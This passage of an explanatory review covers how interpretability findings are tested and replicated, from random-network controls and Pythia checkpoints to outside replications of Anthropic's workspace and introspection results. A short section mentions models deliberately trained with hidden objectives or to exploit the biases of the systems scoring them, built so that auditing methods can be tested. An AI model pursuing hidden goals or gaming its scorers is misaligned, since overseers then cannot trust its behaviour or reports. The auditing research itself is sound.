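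If none of 100 random copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the finding fails the usual 5% test. Twenty copies are the practical minimum, because the smallest *p* they can give is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper applies this to three probing experiments. Probes on BERT, an older Google language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random copies at every layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Its input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the final layer, and the trained layers did significantly better than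 that.

BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment despite these results. A review containing "awful" is easy to classify, and the word is still recognisable after passing through random layers. The test measures what training added beyond that, which is usually what the researcher wants to make a claim about. Even when the test fails, a better probe might find more.

The analyst also chooses which random copy to use. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything, and using an early training checkpoint tests whether the structure appears late. The paper recommends that researchers report which copy they used, and describes passing such a test as "a low bar". A method might reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones but fail to distinguish between two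 algorithms for XOR.

### What public code and weights add

Without access to the model, a reader of the 2022 paper would have had one score, 87%, and no way to find out that it could exceed 100% or fall below zero. With the weights and code, other teams could measure how much the score varied.

Researchers who use the same software may agree partly because they have inherited the same defaults. Miller and colleagues released a software library with their paper, and both Makou's team and Mahale relied on it. Mahale found that one of the library's seven search objectives does not run on the library's own standard task, which outsiders could discover only because the code was public. But the library also lacks at least one defensible ablation method, so Mahale's multiverse left that method out.

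A multiverse analysis also can't find the right setting by majority vote. Which claim is most common in Mahale's study depends partly on how many options of each kind the study included and which of them passed the threshold. Adding three more variants of one ablation method would change the vote even though GPT-2 small stayed the same.

Researchers can reject some settings on other grounds. If a paper describes a circuit as a set of connections, a test that ablates whole components tests a different claim. A method that scores as well on random networks as on trained ones cannot support claims about what a model has learned, and one that misses a mechanism trained into a small transformer is unlikely to be reliable on a large one. For other choices, such as whether to replace ablated activations with zeros or averages, both options are sound but answer different questions. Researchers who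 report a circuit have to state which question they meant, because nobody can recover it from the weights.

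## Whether findings hold across checkpoints, training runs and tasks

*Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it, whether it was there halfway through training, or whether it would appear again with a different seed. Researchers can use a suite of checkpoints to see when a mechanism forms and whether it lasts, and they can repeat training with new seeds to see whether it is an accident of one run.

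### Public suites

Much of this research uses Pythia, a suite of ten language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI, a research group, trained all of them on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. It saved 154 checkpoints of each: one before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each size originally had one training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of five sizes, producing about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was split into batches. Stanford researchers had earlier retrained GPT-2 several times.

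| Suite | Model sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's GPT-2 models | 124M and 355M | 5 | 600 |
| Pythia | Ten, from 14M to 12B | 1 | 154 |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | Five, from 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 |

Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy, so a researcher with only one 410M run would have had a one in five chance of studying one of those two.

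Checking ten runs can show that a finding was a fluke, but a finding that holds in all ten may still fail in others. A mechanism that forms in only 74% of runs would appear in all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.049).

The Allen Institute for AI publishes larger models. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools for looking up which text the model was trained on at each step. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights and releases what its developers call the entire "model flow", meaning every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 20 checkpoints from the first training stage of the 7B model, spread over 1.4 million steps. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that a late checkpoint of the 32B model, at 4.5 trillion tokens, consistently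 generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. Results from the last checkpoint may therefore not hold even for the one shortly before it.

Few groups could afford to train a 32B model ten times. The PolyPythias stop at 410M because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues list only one set of larger models, ten runs of a 7B Llama model, and its checkpoints are not public. For now, researchers have to choose between many runs of small models and detailed records of large ones.

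### Steady algorithms, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the whole of Pythia's training on four tasks:

- Indirect objects: preferring "Mary" to "John" in the sentence about the drink (70 examples).
- Pronouns: continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" (70 examples).
- Years: continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 (200 examples).
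- Verb agreement: continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" (200 examples).

They tested the performance of models with up to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they used a gradient-based method to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of very different sizes learned each task after training on about the same amount of text. In most models, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns (for example, predicting "urs" after "Mr D" if "Mr Durs" appeared earlier), emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned to identify indirect objects.

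Attention heads in Pythia-160M changed function during training. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 specialised in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost that function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance stayed steady. A paper that correctly called head 4.6 a name mover at 20 billion tokens would therefore have been wrong about the finished model.

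To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out how the finished Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects. It then measured how much each step depended on the expected kinds of heads at earlier checkpoints:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could feed this step}}$$

For example, if ablating everything that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowers it by 1.2, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function, and they were also high in the larger models.

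This supports a fairly loose description of the algorithm. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though other sizes do. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia by suppressing the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they suppress the right one. The shares also wouldn't show a change in the features a head responds to, such as the difference between name orders in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues add that the result might differ on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

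### What timing can show

If an attention head and an ability appear at about the same point in training, that is weak evidence that one produces the other, because many things change at once. In Pythia, accuracy starts to improve after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is also about when induction heads and several other kinds of attention head appear. The order in which they appear is more useful, because a mechanism that forms after an ability cannot be what first produced it.

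*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used OLMo-2 checkpoints to separate the parts of a mechanism that picks up labels from examples in the prompt. At the first checkpoint tested, both the 1B and the 7B model could already copy a label that occurs twice. Later, between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, the 1B model learned to withhold an answer when no label recurs. The last ability to form was finding the label that belongs to the right class, which the 7B model could do by 630 billion tokens and the 1B model never learned. The finished 7B model has all three abilities, so testing it alone would not show the order in which they formed. The same tests were useless on Pythia-1.4B because it performed at chance at all six checkpoints tried, so a suite of checkpoints helps only if its models can do the task.

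### The same job in a different place

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, chose about the simplest mechanism available, the attention head that looks at the previous token, and searched for it in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14M to 410M. For each head and each sentence of *n* tokens from a collection of English stories, he calculated

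$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_2$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from the second token to the first, $a_3$ the share from the third to the second, and so on. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

The strongest such head emerged at about 1,000 training steps, almost regardless of seed or model size. One curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when the sizes differed. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads scored higher. The location of the heads was much less regular. In the 14M model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

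A head's number within its layer should not carry over from one training run to another. The model adds the outputs of a layer's heads together, so swapping heads 1 and 2 along with their weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. In a blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that reports "noun phrase heads" at positions 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is no reason to expect them at the same positions after retraining.

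In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026), two runs of a 760M video model had five specialised heads at matching positions, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. But all five were in the first block of the relevant kind, and within that block the runs matched no better than chance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), six runs of a small language model that differed only in seed each used a different small set of heads for the same task, in layer 0 with one seed and in layers 6 and 7 with another. Ablating those heads almost destroyed performance on the task, while ablating random ones had almost no effect.

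He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, returned to indirect objects with GPT-2 small and Stanford's five retrained versions. They replaced the output of a set of heads at the last token with the output from a sentence that had the other answer, and recorded how often the model switched to that answer. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model, as well as every pair among all 144. GPT-2 small needed three heads to switch more than 90% of the time. Each retrained model needed only two, though all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. (These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because they only have to carry the answer at the last token.)

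The seed may not be the whole reason, since Stanford also used a different collection of web text. Counting heads can also exaggerate differences, because with a threshold of 95%, a pair of heads that succeeds 94.9% of the time fails and one that succeeds 95.1% of the time passes. At that threshold, one of Stanford's models went from needing two heads to three and back to two in the second half of its training, while its accuracy barely changed.

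### What counts as the same mechanism

If neither the head's number nor its layer has to match, it is unclear what does. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. His own study tested two of them:

| Respect | What would match | Previous-token heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Not tested by intervention |
| Developmental | When in training they form | Close match |
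| Positional | Their layer, or relative depth | Loose match |
| Relational | The components they work with | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their region of the space of possible weights | Not tested |

He treats function as the only strict requirement and the others as additional grounds for confidence. He measures where the heads attend, so his results don't show how the models use the information.

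Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test in three steps whether two models use the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is.

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm alone.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. "Close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other with little error.
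3. Repeat this *n* times and count the cases, *s*, in which the model's own variant was closer.

There are two comparisons per round, so *s* can be anything from 0 to 2*n*. The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an algorithm, each model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the model's own variant is closer in 19 of 20 comparisons over ten rounds, the score is 0.1.

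Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between that group and the two that count. On the indirect-object task, the averages within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. That fits the differences in copy suppression, but nobody has explained why Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium were more alike than expected, or why Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small were.

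The method still depends on an earlier circuit analysis, because the experimenter has to know which components are safe to alter. If the published circuit omits some important heads, as the 2022 circuit does, the variants may not preserve the algorithm.

### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit could appear at every checkpoint and with every seed and still not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how task-specific circuits are in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

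For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then ablated it and measured

$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{drop from own circuit} - \text{average drop from other tasks' circuits}$$

If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points of accuracy on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs 59 on average, the gap is 1 point. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the components, and once with single neurons:

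| Measure | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples of it. Only the neuron circuit for indirect objects was not task-specific, and ablating it left accuracy unchanged, which is not too surprising for a task that depends so much on attention heads.

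Much of the overlap comes from feed-forward blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, they made up 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared. Some attention heads are just as general. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, whose removal often made models repeat themselves or produce degenerate text. A model in that state will fail at every task, so its failure at addition doesn't show that the removed head is specific to addition.

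This weakens a common inference. Earlier researchers found that the circuits for indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium had 78% of their heads in common, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. It may be one, but Li and Subramani point out that unrelated tasks can overlap heavily too, so the comparison needs an unrelated task as a control. The search method matters as well. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, so they agreed less than one method did across different tasks. (Settings also change the result on a single fixed model, as Mahale's multiverse analysis showed.)

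Some components seem to be task-specific. Ablating those found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Two sets of prompts with the same task name may not share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. Over 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap between the two circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.45 when neither worked on the other's prompts and 0.54 when both did. Because overlap differed so little between these cases, running each circuit on the other's prompts is a much better test than comparing their parts.

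### Errors that repeat in every network

Comparing checkpoints, training runs and tasks can correct claims that a mechanism is general, forms at a certain time or belongs to one task. It is much worse at detecting a mistaken explanation. If a test misidentifies what an attention head does, running it on ten seeds will probably produce the same mistake ten times. Heap and colleagues found interpretable-looking features in Pythia models of several sizes, which would have counted as a successful replication if they had not also run a control on random weights. Correcting such an error takes a different test or a control, and often further work on the original network. Results on public model suites also don't show whether the same mechanisms exist in the much larger models whose weights are private.

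## Findings on models whose weights are not public

Some companies publish interpretability findings about models that nobody else can download. Experimentally, outsiders can only look for the same thing in an open model. If the replication succeeds, the finding is more general than the original paper showed. If it fails, the original finding may be wrong, the two models may differ, or the outsiders may have made a mistake.

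Some invented numbers show how little a failure says about the original. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim about a private model is right. If it is right, an open model will show the same effect 60% of the time, and if it is wrong, 10% of the time. After a failed replication, the reader should still be 64% sure:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.64$$

A test on the original model might detect a real effect 95% of the time. If that test found no effect, the reader's confidence would drop to 18%.

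Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection in Claude models, whose weights are not public, by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to immediately say that it did and name the concept, while staying coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best settings. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, an independent researcher tried this on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and got no passes in 400 trials. Llama wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, and gibberish that named it when the injection was strong.

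The 400 trials covered 20 combinations of settings, with 20 trials each. If Llama had a 20% pass rate under one combination, the chance of seeing no passes in those 20 trials would be only about 1% (0.8^20). But the researcher had the resources to test only two concepts, on a compressed copy of the model. The result is evidence against the idea that any large model trained as an assistant can introspect in this way, but it neither supports nor weakens the Claude result.

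### Attribution graphs and circuit-tracer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in several steps, plans rhymes and handles different languages. Their evidence came largely from attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one prediction. Researchers build it in five steps:

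1. Train transcoders, which are networks that read the input to a feed-forward block and imitate its output using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features.
3. Hold the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their values from that run. The remaining connections between features are linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated exactly.
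4. Add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.
5. Remove the weakest parts of the graph, label the remaining features, and change some of them in the model to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

If a feature receives 5 units of input, 3 from other features and 2 from error nodes, the graph leaves 40% of that input unexplained. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer* that a graph with a large share of error may miss important mechanisms. The graph also can't explain why a head attended where it did, because the attention patterns are fixed.

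Their paper presents an open software library for building these graphs. Three of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and no public implementation of the algorithm existed when they began. The library handles models with up to 14 billion weights, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools, and needs only a single prompt.

Anyone can use circuit-tracer to test how well the method works on Gemma 2 2B, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce a graph for Haiku, because the transcoders must be trained on Haiku's own activations. *Planning or Improvisation?* reported mixed results in replicating rhyme planning on open models. Haiku may have planning features that those models lack, or the original explanation may need revising, and experiments on open models alone cannot determine which.

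### The workspace paper

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that most processing in the brain is unconscious, but a small part enters a shared "workspace", where it becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that works similarly, but take no position on whether it has experiences.

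They looked for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into scores for words as if it were the last layer. The J-lens first corrects for what the later layers usually do. For each layer *ℓ* it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

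where *h* is the residual stream. The fraction measures how much a small nudge at token *t* changes the last layer at the same or a later token *t′*. The average runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. If a nudge raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of two texts, the average is 2. If it raises the score by 3 in one and lowers it by 3 in the other, the average is 0. Averaging therefore picks out directions that tend to make the model say a word whatever the context.

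When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish. So the swap affected deliberate use of the information but not routine prediction.

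The swaps often failed in a systematic test cited by *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article. An ordinary swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and a swap of double strength did so in 101. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some failures involve concepts with no single-token name, which the lens cannot represent. They also say they do not know whether smaller models have such a workspace.

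### Tests of the workspace on open models

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he used an advance draft to repeat many of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B:

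| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Layers fall into distinct bands | Similar, but less clean |
| The model holds a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| Concepts in several languages; misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Poor scores, which Nanda attributes to a strict test and counts as a success |
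| Facts that take two steps to recall | Ambiguous |
| Planning rhymes; arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The ambiguous result concerns questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" If the model first works out "France" and then uses it to find "Paris", swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should change the answer. This swap did change the answer in Claude, and it worked better than swapping "Paris" directly. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Qwen might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without a separate step for the country. Swapping "France" would then work only because its direction resembles that of "Paris". Nanda thinks his questions were probably so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

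Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims. That is fair for the claim that readable intermediate concepts exist, but it overstates how much of the paper replicated. The two results that failed to replicate, rhyme planning and arithmetic, were among the Claude results he found most convincing. He suggests that Qwen may be less capable or that his team may have made errors. He also says he already expected something like this workspace to exist. His replication is still stronger evidence than most of the others, because he works for a competitor, knows the methods well and reported the failures.

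Elie reported a second set of experiments in *J-space, open models*. An AI agent ran them almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Elie calls everything except the introductory note "vibe coded" and says that an expert might find the experimental design senseless. The agent nevertheless found blocks of similar layers in open models, much as Gurnee and colleagues had in Claude.

The agent also tested how long a nudge continues to affect the output. If the middle layers store information for later use, the effect of a nudge there should last longer than the effect of a nudge in any other layers. In six models, the effect of a nudge in the middle layers barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens later. But those texts were only 128 tokens long, so the agent could measure the longest distances only from the first few positions. It repeated the test in two models with texts of 4,096 tokens.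 In the Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 26% of the effect at 12 tokens, compared with 56% in the shorter texts. The effects of nudges in the early layers lasted longest, followed by those in the middle layers.

This contradicts the literal prediction, but the agent made that prediction, not Anthropic. A workspace that later tokens use only when a task requires it could still fade quickly in an average over ordinary text. It is reassuring that the short-text error was corrected and that the data are public. The agent checked the figures against the data, but that cannot show that the experiments were the right ones. These results are best treated as leads until someone with more experience has reviewed the design.

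*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also examines which effects enter the average. It finds that each token mainly influences the output at its own position and at a few particular positions elsewhere in the text, and it proposes leaving out the rest as noise. Weak effects on later tokens may still be useful, though. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's own comparisons, versions of the lens restricted to a single token were only slightly better than the logit lens.

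The most negative result comes from *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner who used AI to help write the code. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the word the model would output next. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The code passed two sensible checks, including one confirming that the J-lens reduces exactly to the logit lens when the correction is switched off.

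The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word on GPT-2, but this is a poor test of a tool meant to find unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on that model. The J-lens also did worse on words up to five tokens ahead, which is harder to dismiss. The way it was fitted probably explains part of the gap. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Nanda's team had skipped the first four because their activations were unusually large. Even with the first 32 left out, the J-lens did worse everywhere. The result limits where the tool is useful, but does not test whether Claude has a workspace.

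On Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, *J-Space* found that the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. *J-Space* did not run a swap on this single example to test whether the model used the concept.

Outsiders could do this within weeks because Anthropic had released its code for the lens. *jspace lenses* provides ready-made lenses for five open models, and *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides them for 24 checkpoints of one training run. Researchers can use the checkpoint lenses to study when such a workspace forms during training, a question Gurnee and colleagues left open.

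### Stand-in models

A developer can also release a substitute for the private model. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, as a test for auditors. It released an open replication of that model in December, and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, in March 2026.

When a developer releases a stand-in for a private model and trains a known behaviour into it, outsiders can count how often an auditing technique finds that behaviour. They still can't check what the original auditors reported about the private model, because the stand-in comes from a separate training run and may work differently inside. Retrained copies of GPT-2 small, for example, used different attention heads for the same task.

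Testing interpretability techniques on models deliberately trained to misbehave may make the techniques look better than they are. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a private Claude model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers. Nanda was impressed but cautioned that training a model for one narrow purpose can keep that subject active in its internal processing all the time. A harmful goal that arose during ordinary training might produce a much weaker signal.

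### A laboratory checks its own suggestion

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied Haiku's virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature would drive another directly through the residual stream. Many of these weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. The researchers suggested that such weights were interference, a side effect of superposition in the residual stream. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledged in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this suggestion had been made "without further evidence" and looked for supporting evidence.

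They didn't go back to Haiku. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had studied the idea in an artificial setting, and the new paper moved to a real but tiny language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The team measured how much each virtual weight helps:

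$$\text{helpfulness} = \text{loss without the weight} - \text{loss with it}$$

A negative value means that the model predicts text better without that weight. For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually counteract it.

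Interference therefore exists in a trained language model, and a large virtual weight may not be part of a mechanism. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. But nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights helped at least slightly on average, which would leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model.

The new result makes the suggestion about Haiku more plausible but does not test it. Anthropic has Haiku's weights, so lack of access did not prevent a test. Turner and colleagues chose a tiny model because measuring helpfulness takes substantial resources even in a model that small and scales poorly to large ones. Outsiders could train a similar model to check the new result, but they depend on Anthropic to disclose which of its claims about Haiku lacked evidence.

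### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, hoping to make the models easier to understand. They then pruned each model to find the smallest set of parts that could still do a narrow task. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from ordinary models and looked readable. Turner and colleagues cite a follow-up by Drori, who found that such circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation even when they are small and readable.

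Drori trained new models for this, using code similar to the code that OpenAI had released, and did not test OpenAI's own circuits. Drori worked outside OpenAI but in an Anthropic fellowship, with Turner and Wu as mentors. The main result held up on two tasks and more weakly on a third: sparse models usually gave smaller circuits. Drori then found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the model does not use:

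- Pruning "found" a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to say "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
- Some parts changed their role. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
- In one circuit, an attention head that normally looks back at the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.
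- Some circuits relied on a shortcut. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. When both people had the same gender, one full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of its circuits were almost always wrong.

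The last of these is the strongest evidence, because the full model could not have relied on the shortcut. However, Drori replaced the removed parts with zeros, where OpenAI's team used averages, and concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The experiments therefore show that this kind of pruning can mislead, but not that any particular circuit OpenAI published is wrong. Drori adds that the experiments provide little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

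Drori had also cited earlier work that found working circuits in random networks. One reader replied that finding a usable screw by searching through scrap metal would not prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The reader had in mind networks whose parts are trained after selection, and withdrew the objection when Drori pointed out that the cited circuits involved no such training. Another researcher recommended a harder test that removes random or deliberately damaging combinations of the parts outside the circuit, because their effects can cancel out when all of them are removed at once.

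### Why developers withhold weights, and supervised access

Developers give three main reasons for keeping weights private. The first is misuse. Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall a copy or cut off a user. The second is security, since hostile governments and criminals could run a powerful model without monitoring. The third is commercial. A competitor with the weights could sell the same model without paying to train it.

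Anthropic has studied how to filter dangerous material out of training data and how to confine dual-use knowledge to modules that can be switched off. This work could weaken the first reason but would not affect the commercial one.

Supporters of supervised access argue that outside researchers can check a finding without having the weights. A researcher could send an experiment to the developer, who would run it on the original model and return the measurements. Contracts, logging and limits on the volume of data would make the model hard to copy. Supporters also argue that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety evidence, and that testing a model's replies cannot settle claims about its internal workings.

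Even limited access would do much to resolve the disputes described above. An outsider could inject more concepts into Claude Opus, or test whether "France" still beats "Paris" in Sonnet on a fresh set of questions. Rival companies have cooperated before, as when Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models in 2025. But a developer that grants access also chooses who gets it and which experiments to allow, and it can withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiments.

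## How often published circuit findings have been revised

Nobody seems to have counted how many published circuit findings later research has revised. The revisions described so far came to light because somebody took an interest in a particular claim, so they are a poor guide to the many claims that nobody has retested. A few studies provide partial evidence by putting several circuits through the same tests or by auditing a group of papers. (The failure rates in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) don't help, because they concern research done by AI agents.)

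### Several circuits, the same tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits against three ideals:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should each outscore the other on about half of the examples.
- Independence: with the circuit disabled, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the whole model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random.

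Two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the one for induction (continuing a repeated pattern) failed only the equivalence test, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two failed all three tests. One identifies indirect objects, and the other, "greater-than", predicts an end year for a war that is later than its start year.

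These tests are harsh. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would fail the first one, because the model would score higher every time. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their indirect-object circuit was a perfect copy of the model, so its failure doesn't contradict them. Shi and colleagues also found that all four circuits were far better than random parts of the model, although two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

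How often circuit findings need revision depends on how incomplete an explanation is allowed to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. If any explanation below 100% needs revision, almost every circuit finding does.

A later team can also make a circuit worse by revising it to improve its faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped some parts of four published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They then checked whether the version with the better faithfulness score also better matched the model's answers on new prompts. For greater-than, they counted correct answers instead. When they replaced the ablated signals with zeros, the version with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 55.6% of comparisons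 between the published greater-than circuit and an altered one. When they used signals from other prompts, this happened in only 1.7%.

Ablation changes the inputs that the surviving parts receive, and some circuits happen to perform better on the altered inputs. Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 of the persistent wrong choices, and 96 reversed. Their measure also involves ablation, so it has the same problem to some extent. Still, a higher faithfulness score alone does not show that a new circuit corrects an old one.

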